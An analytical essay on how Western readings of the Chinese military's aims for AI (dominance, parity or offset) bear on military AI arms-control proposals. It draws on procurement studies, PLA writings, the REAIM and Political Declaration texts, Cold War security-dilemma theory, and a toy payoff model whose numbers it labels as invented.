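# How judgments of PLA AI intent shape Western military AI arms-control proposals

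## The PLA's AI programme and the kinds of arms control proposed for it

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, is building artificial intelligence into its weapons, command systems and logistics. Western governments, commissions and research institutes have responded by proposing arms control, meaning agreed limits on weapons or their use, whether legally binding or only political. Some analysts want to ban particular military uses of AI, while others would settle for regular meetings. A third group doubts that an agreement with Beijing is worth much and would rather keep China from getting advanced chips. These differences reflect an older disagreement about what the PLA wants from AI.

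### Intelligentization and its dates

The PLA calls its AI programme intelligentization and treats it as the third stage of its modernization. Stokes (2024), in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, explained the stages to a commission that advises the US Congress. Mechanization means fielding modern equipment. Informatization means linking that equipment to networks such as satellite navigation. Intelligentization adds AI, along with quantum computing, big data and other new technologies. For example, a mechanized artillery battery has modern guns, an informatized one receives target coordinates over a network, and an intelligentized one has software that picks targets out of sensor data and allocates the guns. The PLA was testing an AI system for artillery targeting by April 2023.

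The programme has three target dates. In 2020, when the PLA declared mechanization achieved, the Party leadership set a goal for 2027, the PLA's centenary, of speeding up all three stages together instead of finishing one before starting the next. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, wants modernization "basically" complete by 2035 and a "world-class" military by the middle of the century. The Pentagon dates that last goal to 2049 in the preface to its 2025 China report, reprinted in Small Wars Journal (2025).

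The 2027 date matters most because the Pentagon connects it with the ability to fight over Taiwan. *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson, 2026) summarizes the Pentagon's judgment that the PLA is still advancing towards the 2027 goal despite extensive purges of its leadership. The goals for AI are loose. The wording for 2027 concerns speed and sets no level of capability, and "world-class" could mean as good as the best military or better than it. Xi's latest instruction is no more exact. At the end of July 2026, he told a Politburo study session that the PLA should "gradually build an intelligent military system" (Varma, 2026, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*), and the word "gradually" suggests that he does not expect to finish in 2027.

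The PLA's purchases show more about its AI programme than its slogans do. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed 343 PLA equipment contracts and found AI spending in seven areas: autonomous vehicles, surveillance and reconnaissance, maintenance and logistics, information and electronic warfare, simulation and training, command and control, and automated target recognition. It is harder to establish what the PLA has in service, because satellites can photograph a drone but not the software that flies it. Stokes, writing in early 2024, found little public evidence of fielded systems. Two years later, Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, described a faster pace, with AI spreading through intelligence work and uncrewed vehicles, and robot dogs running on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, although none of this equipment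 has been used in a war.

### Three readings of intent

On the dominance reading, the PLA wants to use AI to surpass the US military. Chinese writers call this "overtaking on the curve", as when a trailing racing car passes the leader at a bend. The bend here is a change in technology, when a force that could never catch up in aircraft carriers might take the lead in a kind of warfare that is new to everyone.

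On the parity reading, the PLA wants AI to catch up with US forces and avoid being overmatched. Yuan finds that many current PLA projects aim to narrow gaps with the United States. Chinese analysts also fear that American AI could sift surveillance data to locate China's missile launchers and submarines, leaving China unable to retaliate after a nuclear attack. An analyst who gives weight to this fear will see much of the PLA's programme as defensive.

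On the offset reading, the PLA wants AI to cancel particular US strengths without matching them. The clearest support is a PLA concept called multidomain precision warfare. US forces draw their power from networks, so they depend on the links between their parts. A Chinese commander who can cut a ship's satellite connection or supply system does not need to sink the ship. Stokes points out that finding these weak points during a battle takes more data and speed than human staffs can manage, which is why the PLA wants AI for the task.

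These are ideal types, and authors mix them in practice. Yuan's paper contains material for all three. Stokes describes an offset doctrine but also worries that many small gains from AI, in maintenance and training as much as in combat, could tip the overall military balance towards Beijing. The three readings could also all be true of the PLA itself. Its planners might want to offset US networks in a war over Taiwan in the near term, reach parity by 2035 and pull ahead by 2049. An analyst's reading would then depend partly on how far ahead he was looking.

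### From talks to caps, and the alternatives to agreement

Dialogue is the least restrictive measure, since the parties commit only to meeting. In *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Stokes and Daniel Remler gave two cases that US and Chinese officials could work through in advance. In one, an AI system launches a cyberattack against the wrong target. In the other, one country's autonomous drone ship collides with one of the other country's ships. Officers who had already discussed such an event would have a better chance of telling an accident from an attack.

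A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a notification or a hotline, that makes a military's behaviour easier to interpret without limiting its forces. For example, the PLA might warn the US Navy before it exercises a drone swarm near American ships. Stokes has suggested that the two militaries exchange selected information about how they test and evaluate their AI systems. Both sides are familiar with such measures because they developed a limited set of military ones between 1998 and 2015.

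Norms are standards of conduct that each state applies to its own forces. One existing norm is that a military should be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that starts to behave in unintended ways. For an uncrewed aircraft flying beside a crewed fighter, that means a working off-switch, which no other state inspects.

Under an application limit, states ban or restrict one military use of AI and leave other uses unrestricted. The best-known example is a rule that people, not AI, decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Yuan notes that China has called for agreements that would prohibit attacks by AI-enabled weapons on another country's strategic assets. Under such an agreement, the PLA could still use AI to route supplies or fly fighter jets.

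Broad caps, the most restrictive kind of proposal, limit a whole class of systems or a total quantity, whatever the purpose. Examples include a ceiling on the number of autonomous combat aircraft and a complete ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Few great powers support such measures. The United States has historically resisted full bans and preferred to speak of "responsible use", according to CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), and Stokes calls Beijing's policy on regulating lethal autonomous weapons ambiguous.

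A government can also try to protect itself without the other side's consent. Denial means keeping an adversary from gaining a capability or from using it successfully. US export controls on advanced semiconductors aim to do the first, and spare satellite links that keep a fleet connected after a PLA attack would do the second. Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to attack because the attack would fail or bring unacceptable losses. The Pentagon's Replicator Initiative, a programme to field large numbers of cheap autonomous drones, serves this purpose in the western Pacific. Neither approach requires an agreement, but in practice both can be pursued alongside one. Stokes's testimony recommended tighter technology controls and stronger US military AI as well as norms and talks with Beijing, though with modest expectations of the talks.

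### The agreements that exist

States have so far produced political documents on military AI that impose no legal obligations. The United States leads one effort, and the Netherlands and South Korea began the other, a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM).

| Document | Date | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration | February 2023, revised that November | 54 by March 2024 | Yes | No |
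| REAIM "Call to Action", The Hague | February 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| REAIM "Blueprint for Action", Seoul | 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| REAIM "Pathways to Action", A Coruña | February 2026 | 45 on Spain's official list | No | No |

The United States unveiled the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* at the Hague summit, and at first no other country publicly signed it. A revised version in November 2023, which dropped the original's provisions on nuclear weapons, won much more support. Amber Wang's list of supporters in the South China Morning Post that month included Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. By the first meeting of endorsing states in March 2024, the total was 54, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of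 AI* (2024). The total has hardly changed since then, as Stokes and Remler counted 54 countries besides the United States in May 2026.

Under the declaration's ten measures, endorsing states undertake, among other things, to carry out legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence systems, test systems throughout their working lives, and train operators against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's recommendation without thinking. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explained that the declaration's scope runs from weapons to payroll software; Shawn Steene, a Pentagon official, had helped develop the text. They also made clear that outsiders gain little from the declaration, because a system's documentation must be open to audit by the state's own defence personnel but nobody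 else has a right to see it. Each endorsing state promises to publish "appropriate" information about what it has done, but decides for itself what is appropriate. A state can therefore endorse the declaration without giving up any weapons, and a rival cannot use it to check on other states.

At the REAIM summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, the Spanish government wanted to turn agreed principles into "effective and tangible measures" (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Summit 2026*). The summit instead produced a set of 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information about national oversight where security allows. Of the 85 countries present, 35 signed on the day (Waldersee, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 2026). Others joined later, and the declaration now lists 45 (Spain's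 Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *A Coruña Declaration*, 2026).

Even the A Coruña document was cautious. In RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu noted that it left out three of the five core recommendations of an international commission set up by the REAIM process, including a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They also pointed out that it was the first REAIM document that neither the United States nor China endorsed.

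Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described the obstacle at the summit as a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments would like restrictions but fear being the only ones to observe them. Jin Liang, a reporter for the Party newspaper Beijing Daily, gave more specific reasons, relayed in the Geopolitechs newsletter's *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Jin said that Washington stayed out to protect its technological lead and its freedom to deploy quickly, and that Beijing stayed out because the principles were vague and could lock in the advantage of the countries that moved first, while China was still catching up and needed room to develop. Jin is a biased source on American motives, and his explanation of Chinese motives is useful mainly as evidence that Beijing wants others to see it as the power that is behind.

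The head of the Chinese delegation, Li Chijiang, took a similar position. He urged all countries to stop pursuing absolute military advantage and said that China would not enter an AI arms race, though it would continue intelligentization. Western analysts who think the PLA seeks parity can take this as a fair statement of policy, while those who think it seeks dominance will see it as a request for the leading country to slow down.

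### Official and unofficial talks

Because the two largest military powers have no current multilateral text in common, much of the work on limits takes place in talks between them. In official talks, or Track 1, diplomats and officers speak for their governments and can commit them. In Track II talks, unofficial experts, typically academics and retired officers, can try out ideas that no government is yet willing to endorse. Officials also attend Track 1.5 talks, but in a private capacity. Nothing agreed in Track II or Track 1.5 talks is binding.

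Unofficial channels matter more between Washington and Beijing than they might elsewhere, because official dialogue has been limited. Yuan writes that US-Chinese dialogue on nuclear weapons stagnated at the Track II level and that official engagement was even more limited. On military AI, the official results are brief statements by leaders. The latest is the understanding between Donald Trump and Xi, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

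### Whether the reading should change the proposal

Suppose two American analysts disagree only about what the PLA wants. They have read the same contracts and agree on China's capabilities and on how easily either side could cheat. Both know of the study cited by Yuan which found that China has placed advanced sensors in the oceans and in space, with the eventual goal of tracking US submarines around the globe. One analyst sees the sensors as part of a drive to surpass the US Navy, and concludes that Washington should build quieter submarines and cut off China's supply of the chips that process the data. The other sees them as an attempt to cancel out a single American strength, and proposes a mutual ban on using AI to hunt submarines that carry nuclear missiles.

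Both recommendations sound reasonable, but they may not follow from the analysts' different views of PLA intent. A ban on hunting missile submarines might serve the United States whatever the PLA intended, provided that someone could verify it. If nobody could, the second analyst's belief that China's aims are more limited would not make the ban workable. And both analysts might support a hotline for drone collisions, since neither navy wants collisions. Should two people who disagree only about what the PLA wants propose different agreements, and if so, which ones?

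## How Western analysts infer what the PLA wants from AI

Analysts outside China have to infer the PLA's aims. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) points out that the PLA has released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare. The PLA also keeps its definition of "intelligentized" vague. Analysts work from what the PLA asks companies to build, what its engineers publish in journals, what its officers write in its newspaper, and what the Pentagon is willing to say in public.

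### Requests to suppliers

When the PLA wants a product from a company, it often publishes a request for proposals, which describes the product and invites bids. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. All three work at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which had earlier reviewed 343 PLA contracts. They used keywords and a language model to find the AI-related requests, had the model translate them, and then read a large subset themselves, consulting the original Chinese. They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, and left most requests for robots, autonomous vehicles, chips and satellites to later papers.

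The PLA was experimenting with AI in every domain of warfare. One notice was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another described a deepfake system with a searchable library of video, audio and images for swapping faces and producing false scenes. Several were for software to recognize submarines from sonar data or calculate satellite orbits. Most budgets were small and many deadlines fell within three to six months, so these were probably trials. The researchers found no request for a major weapons system.

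A request shows only that somebody in the PLA wanted a product, not that a supplier delivered it, that it worked or that any unit adopted it. The collection also leaves out classified purchases, and it probably overrepresents products that commercial firms can make, because the PLA published the notices partly to attract companies from outside the traditional arms industry. Probasco and colleagues chose not to count requests by task, since many notices covered several tasks or gave too little detail, so the "emphasis" they report on countering US strengths at sea and in space is not based on a count. Other researchers cannot easily check this finding, because the notices are no longer online and the CSET team withheld references to individual documents.

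Some of the notices are ambiguous even in the original Chinese. The phrase for "target detection" can also mean ordinary object detection, so a request that sounds like preparation for attacking satellites may concern tracking them. Data on water temperature and salinity help navies find submarines, but also help fishing fleets and weather forecasters. The researchers assumed a military or security purpose at sea because the PLA was the buyer, which is reasonable but unconfirmed.

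### The same requests under three readings

Analysts who hold the dominance reading start with the breadth and speed of the PLA's AI experiments. They see the PLA trying out AI for cyber defence, targeting, propaganda and high command all at once, which is more than a military would need to repair a few weaknesses. Short contracts let it drop failures quickly and build on what works. The CSET researchers' own *Foreign Affairs* article, *China's AI Arsenal* (March 2026), comes close to this reading. It describes a transformation of the whole force and says that the PLA intends to use AI "to gain military advantage over the United States".

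The same article also provides the best evidence for the parity reading. The PLA has asked for large quantities of small, cheap drones, much as the Pentagon did under its Replicator Initiative. Some requests looked "strikingly similar" to Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's project to connect the sensors, commanders and weapons of all its services. A military that copies its rival's programmes usually believes it is behind. This suggests a less alarming explanation for the breadth of the PLA's requests, since a force that trails in most fields has to buy in most fields. The CSET researchers expect the PLA's fast experiments to keep the gap between the two militaries narrow, which means they forecast China catching up rather than leading.

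The requests about submarines and satellites matter most for the offset reading. American submarines are generally harder to detect than Chinese ones and could play a large part in a war over Taiwan. The PLA asked for software to map underwater noise, pick out vessels from that noise, and predict the layers of warm and cold water that bend sonar signals. It also sought tools to detect and jam satellite communications, and *China's AI Arsenal* also lists small robots that could latch onto a satellite and disable it. A country can do all of this without building a submarine fleet or satellite network as good as the American one.

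Each reading can also explain the evidence for the others, as submarine tracking shows. On the dominance reading, the PLA is attacking one of the last areas of clear US superiority. On the parity reading, it is trying to do to American submarines what the US Navy can already do to Chinese ones. On the offset reading, it is tracking submarines because finding one is cheaper than building an equivalent one. All three analysts can quote the same notice because it specifies what the software must do, but not how much capability the PLA would consider enough.

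Other evidence could better distinguish the dominance reading from the parity reading. Large, sustained PLA orders in a field where it already led the United States would support the dominance reading, while spending on a capability that levelled off once the PLA had matched the American version would support the parity reading. Two years of prototype requests cannot show either pattern.

Some of the requests fit none of the three readings. Chinese leaders do not trust the judgment of their own officers, few of whom have any combat experience. PLA writers use the phrase "five incapables" for officers who struggle to assess a situation, understand their superiors' intent or cope with surprises. Probasco and colleagues think this distrust is one reason the PLA wants decision-support software, which analyses a situation and recommends actions. A military with weak officers would find such software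 useful whether it hoped to surpass the United States or merely to avoid embarrassment. The requests also include portable deepfake systems for use in Tibet, which have more to do with control at home than with the US Navy.

### What engineers and officers write

Analysts look to Chinese military writing for the PLA's reasons for wanting AI, because procurement notices describe only products. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), from the American research institute RAND, reviews more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025. It draws on 16 journals in which PLA-affiliated researchers publish, as well as newspaper articles and statements by senior officers.

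Most of this research concerned the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Engineers wrote about recognizing enemy radars, guiding missiles and keeping drones in formation, and much less about logistics. They also openly acknowledged obstacles, including a shortage of real combat data and commanders who do not understand AI. On two of the most ambitious ideas, using AI to speed up battlefield decisions and having many machines fight as a team, the RAND researchers found only conceptual discussion in PLA publications and no evidence of practical use. Later, in January 2026, state television reported tests in which one operator controlled more than 200 drones.

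The articles do not settle what the PLA intends. Wang and colleagues describe its most ambitious goal as matching or exceeding US capabilities by mid-century, which could mean either parity or dominance. Individual authors also differ. Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, wrote that intelligentization should create "a new generational gap" with the armed forces of developed countries, which suggests a goal of dominance. Zhou Xiaoli, at the same university, and others present AI as a source of low-cost asymmetric advantage, which is closer to an offset.

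The RAND team had only abstracts or summaries for some articles, and could not tell which articles mattered because they were too recent for citation counts to be meaningful. The team also acknowledged that academic work may not reflect what PLA units do. Its main argument that the journals are representative is that the research matches the PLA's public goal of improving its kill chains. This argument is weak, because a list that includes *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Modern Defense Technology* would lean towards weapons whatever the PLA's priorities were.

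The PLA Daily is closer to the leadership because it is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the armed forces. Koichiro Takagi, a Japanese colonel writing in an American military journal, read all of its roughly 370 articles on military theory from 2023. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025), he reports that 132 of them discussed intelligentization. Forty dealt with command decisions and 27 with unmanned weapons, while smaller numbers covered manipulating opinion and monitoring the battlefield.

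Takagi examined whether PLA writers were too enthusiastic about AI and found that they knew its weaknesses well, including poor data, enemy deception and the danger of losing control of weapons. They were still willing to rely on it because they expected it to produce a new form of war in which many present problems would no longer matter. This view rested on the idea that first-class armies design wars and second-class armies respond to them. Takagi concludes that the PLA means to beat the US military under rules the PLA has set. This implies that the PLA seeks dominance, although the same writers advise designing the new warfare around an enemy's weaknesses, as an advocate of offset would.

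Newspaper articles are hard to use as evidence of plans because they are partly exhortation. According to the notes to *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, the PLA Daily's regular column on intelligentized warfare had published more than 70 instalments by April 2023, so the number of articles reflects an editorial decision as well as officers' interests. The tone has become more urgent since then. Liu reports in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* that, after the US-Israeli campaign against Iran, a PLA Daily commentary called AI-driven warfare a "turning point" and pressed the PLA to integrate AI faster. An editor who wanted officers to hurry would print such a commentary whether the PLA hoped to lead or feared being left behind.

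### Kania's account of a changing aim

The American analyst Elsa Kania offered a way to reconcile these signals. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), which set out her early view, drew on Chinese official plans, media reports, technical papers and articles by civilian and military scholars. Between 2017 and 2021 she argued that the PLA had long relied on asymmetric tools, meaning weapons that threaten a stronger enemy's weak points, but was now aiming to equal and eventually overtake US forces. If she is right, the PLA is moving from the aim described by the offset reading to the one described by the dominance reading.

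Senior officers gave her argument some support. In October 2017 Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, of the Central Military Commission, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. But Liu was responsible for military science and technology, which gave him a strong incentive to describe new technology as a historic chance. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, also found that the PLA was still working out what a battlefield dominated by AI would look like. Chinese authors used the term "intelligentization" inconsistently, so it is risky to infer a change in the PLA's aims from their use of it.

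Later evidence supports half of Kania's argument. The Chinese defence experts Bresnick studied, who wrote between 2020 and 2022, saw AI as a chance to catch up with or surpass the United States, though most thought the PLA was still behind. But the PLA does not seem to have abandoned its asymmetric approach. The 2023 and 2024 requests concerning submarines and satellites suggest that it added larger ambitions to the old ones. An analyst who accepts Kania's view of where the PLA is heading can therefore still expect it to use AI to offset American strengths in a war over Taiwan in the next few years.

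### The Pentagon's judgment

Pentagon analysts can use secret intelligence, which gives their annual report on Chinese military power an authority that outside studies lack. *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (Noury, 2025) reported that the December 2025 edition called China's build-up "historic" and judged that it leaves the United States increasingly vulnerable. Earlier editions were more specific about how the PLA would fight. In 2022 the Pentagon identified "system destruction" as the PLA's likely guiding theory of war, under which it would try to paralyse an enemy by striking communications, sensors and command posts. The 2024 edition described the PLA's core operational concept as multidomain precision warfare, in which AI helps to find such weak points.

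Taken together, the Pentagon's statements are consistent with China using an offset strategy, but the goal of a "world-class" military by 2049 leaves China's ultimate ambition unclear. Growing American vulnerability does not reveal China's purpose either, because Chinese missiles that could survive an American first strike would make the United States more vulnerable even if Beijing wanted only the ability to retaliate. Readers of the public report also cannot see the intelligence behind its conclusions, and the Pentagon, like General Liu, has budgets to defend.

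### Whether Chinese experts fear escalation

It matters a good deal for arms control whether the PLA worries about escalation, in which a conflict grows beyond what leaders intended, at worst into nuclear war. A military that fears losing control of a crisis has its own reasons to accept limits, whatever it thinks of the United States. Two of the main studies appear to contradict each other on whether the PLA has this fear.

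*Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (Bresnick, 2024) reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles on AI and future warfare. Nearly all that touched on escalation argued that AI would make it harder to control. The writers feared that machines would act faster than leaders could think, that opaque systems would behave in unexpected ways, and that faults in nuclear command systems could start a war by accident. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found little discussion in PLA literature of escalation or related dangers, such as AI systems acting outside human control.

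Bresnick's articles appear to come from the collection described in the earlier *Roadblocks* report, a set of 130 articles on military AI, 59 of which discussed obstacles to its use. If they do, the studies differ in several ways that might explain the conflict, and Takagi's reading of the PLA Daily is a useful third case.

| Study | Dates of articles | Material | Method of selection | Concern about escalation |
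|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bresnick | 2020 to 2022 | Articles in a national journal database | Keywords pairing AI with "deterrence", "nuclear weapons", "strategic stability" or "weapon" | Widespread |
| Takagi | 2023 | PLA Daily | Every article on military theory | Raised in many articles |
| Wang and colleagues | January 2024 to July 2025 | 16 mostly technical journals, plus news media | Journals added one by one as the search widened; keywords for news | Little |

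PLA affiliates wrote 20 of the 59 articles behind Bresnick's finding, and people in the defence industry wrote another 16, compared with 12 by academics at civilian universities. The conflict between the two findings is therefore hard to explain by supposing that soldiers leave the subject to civilians. The most common affiliation was the National University of Defense Technology, and the RAND team had reviewed the complete journal output of that university's College of Intelligence Science. Researchers at the same university thus appear on both sides of the disagreement, probably because they work in different fields.

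The choice of journals explains much more. A search for "strategic stability" will find authors who care about it. None of the seven journals that appear most often in Bresnick's collection is on RAND's list, which includes *Control Theory and Applications* and *Acta Automatica Sinica*. An engineer writing there about how drones avoid collisions has little reason to mention nuclear war. But in 2022 *Command Information Systems and Technology*, a technical journal on RAND's list, published an article that Bresnick cites on the risks of using AI in nuclear command and early warning.

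Nobody can yet rule out a change over time. The PLA Daily allows the best comparison, because both Takagi and the RAND team used it. Takagi found that many of its articles in 2023 warned that unmanned weapons could cause unintended first strikes, or that military operations could move faster than political decisions. If the RAND researchers saw little of this in 2024 and 2025, the newspaper may have shifted its attention from the dangers of AI to its uses. Tighter censorship could have the same effect, and Bresnick had warned that it might distort such collections. But Takagi did not count the warnings, and the RAND team searched the news by keyword instead of reading every article, so a real decline and a difference in method would look the same. Running Bresnick's keywords on articles from 2024 and 2025 could test this.

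The RAND researchers wrote that they could not determine why the subject was missing. They suggested that PLA authors might lack interest in it, might discuss it only in classified or internal journals, or might regard it as a matter for specialists outside the military. They also quoted an exception, a 2024 warning by three researchers, including a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, that autonomous weapons would make a "hegemonic country" (plainly the United States) readier to intervene abroad. Some PLA concern about escalation may therefore appear as criticism of American policy, which a search for discussions of China's own risks would miss.

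Bresnick's finding is the firmer of the two. Articles that express the worry prove that it exists, even though he did not say how many there were, while near-silence in 16 journals proves little about the PLA as a whole. But his finding is about scholars, and he warns that none of the articles is authoritative guidance. Official conduct has suggested the opposite attitude. PLA guidance from 2013 treated measured escalation as a useful political tool. Beijing cut military channels after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, and it did not answer the US defence secretary's calls during the spy balloon incident of 2023.

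Experts who fear escalation may still have ambitious aims for military AI. Most of the experts in the *Roadblocks* study thought that AI could encourage pre-emptive strikes and make wars harder to contain, but they still appeared to want the PLA to develop it because they saw it as China's best chance of winning.

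## Why beliefs about intent and cheating change the choice of measure

An American who expects the PLA to break an agreement may still support it if a breach would do little damage or if US intelligence would catch it quickly. Beliefs about PLA intent therefore matter more for some measures than for others. International relations theorists worked out most of this reasoning during the Cold War, and the Western debate about military AI still relies on their ideas.

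### The security dilemma

*Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz, 1950) describes how groups can become rivals without wanting to. Where no higher authority protects them from one another, each group gathers power so that others cannot attack or dominate it. Its neighbours then feel less safe and gather power themselves.

Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Before the First World War, for example, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could cut off Germany's trade and isolate its colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British saw it as a weapon aimed at them and often overlooked the threat their own fleet posed to Germany.

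Speed is the clearest case with AI. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argued that a military that automates its reactions puts slower opponents at risk, so they automate too. Both may end up with less control over their forces and no lasting advantage. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". Scharre preferred the term "security dilemma" to "arms race" because military spending on AI was still small. One estimate for 2020 put US military AI research at $5 billion, about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget.

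In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Charles Glaser re-examined Jervis's argument and pointed out that making a rival less secure might deter it from attacking. The harm comes from the rival's response, which can leave both sides poorer and no safer. Glaser held that competition is sometimes rational even when the rival will arm in reply, and that in other situations a state does better with restraint or arms control. A government needs a view of its rival's motives to know which situation it is in.

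### Two opposite mistakes about a rival

Jervis had earlier contrasted two models of how governments bring on wars they did not want. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe them as "similar in kind and opposite in substance". In both, a government adopts a policy to make its rival comply, and the policy backfires. In the spiral model, the government threatens a rival that wanted only safety, and the rival takes the threat as proof of aggression and arms. In the deterrence model, the government makes a concession to an ambitious rival, which takes it as weakness and makes new demands.

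Jervis gave an example of each mistake. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, told the Senate that any nation which thought the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing "when no man pursueth". Acheson assumed that Moscow knew the alliance was defensive, so he took any Soviet objection as a sign of guilt. An American official who assumes that Beijing knows the Replicator drones are defensive will take Chinese complaints about them as a sign of guilt too. British leaders in the 1930s made the opposite mistake. They treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly because of their views on how the First World War had started.

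Glaser calls the two kinds of rival security-seeking and greedy. A security-seeking state takes risks only because it feels unsafe, while a greedy state wants to expand for other reasons. Western analysts who hold the dominance reading usually treat China as greedy and recommend deterrence. Those who hold the parity reading tend to see it as a security-seeker and worry about spirals. These pairings are loose, because a PLA that felt safe only when it was stronger than the US military would be seeking both security and dominance. The offset reading does not match either type in particular, since China could want to cut American satellite links to defend itself or to take Taiwan.

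Watching a rival more closely may not reveal its intent. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, observed that the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss. Recent research suggested that Nikita Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to put pressure on the Western position in West Berlin, which looks offensive. But he cared about Berlin largely because he wanted to shore up East Germany and keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons, and those aims look defensive. Historians had the archives of both sides and still disagreed, while analysts of the PLA have to rely on procurement notices and newspaper articles.

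### A model of the decision to restrain

A small model can show how a belief about China becomes a choice of measure. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that Washington must decide whether to observe a limit on military AI without knowing whether Beijing will do the same. Each of the four possible outcomes has a value to the United States:

- **R**: both countries restrain themselves.
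- **T**: the United States competes while China restrains itself.
- **P**: both compete.
- **S**: the United States restrains itself while China competes, so China exploits it.

Let p be the chance that China reciprocates. On average, restraint is then worth pR + (1 − p)S to Washington, and competition is worth pT + (1 − p)P. If R is larger than T, restraint is the better choice when

p > (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T))

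P − S is how much worse off Washington is if China exploits its restraint than if both sides compete. R − T is how much Washington gains by matching China's restraint instead of taking advantage of it. The larger P − S is, the more confident Washington has to be in China's restraint to restrain itself.

Jervis used the same four outcomes to describe two games. In the Stag Hunt, each player likes mutual cooperation best (R is above T) and defects only out of fear that the other will. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player would rather exploit a cooperative partner (T is above R), so both greed and fear are reasons to defect. By these definitions, the "prisoner's dilemma" that Brekelmans described at A Coruña is a Stag Hunt if the governments he had in mind really want restrictions. The difference matters because reassurance can solve a Stag Hunt.

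Governments do not always consider all four outcomes. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, on the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did and if both did, but did not mention the possibility that neither would. He concluded that Britain should build.

Here are three measures with invented values:

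| Measure | R | T | P | S | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad cap, no cheating caught | 4 | 3 | 1 | −5 | 0.86 |
| Broad cap, 70% of cheating caught in time | 4 | 3 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.64 |
| Hotline | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.29 |

The broad cap might be a ceiling on autonomous combat aircraft. It would bring large benefits if both sides kept to it, but China could win a war by secretly building more, so S is −5. The loss from exploitation is 6 and the gain from joint restraint is 1, which gives a threshold of 6/7, or 0.86. Few Western analysts of any school are that confident that Beijing would comply.

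If US intelligence catches cheating in 70% of cases, early enough for Washington to build its own aircraft and return to the ordinary competition worth 1, the average result of Chinese cheating becomes 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−5), or −0.8, and the threshold falls to 0.64. The hotline offers much less, but an unanswered call leaves Washington only slightly worse off than having no hotline, so Washington needs only a 29% chance that Beijing will pick up.

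Detecting a breach helps only if somebody acts on it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If US officials responded to only half of the cheating they detected, the effective rate would be 35% and the threshold would rise back to 0.80. This complaint is about American behaviour, so it would hold even if an analyst took a fairly favourable view of the PLA.

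### Which disagreements about China matter

Suppose a sceptic puts p at 0.3 for all three measures and an optimist puts it at 0.7. Both accept the hotline and both reject the cap without detection. They disagree only about the cap with 70% detection, which the optimist would sign and the sceptic would not. With these payoffs, inspectors would need to catch about 61% of cheating for the optimist to find the cap worth signing, and 93% for the sceptic. A dispute about Chinese intentions may therefore appear as a dispute about how much verification is enough.

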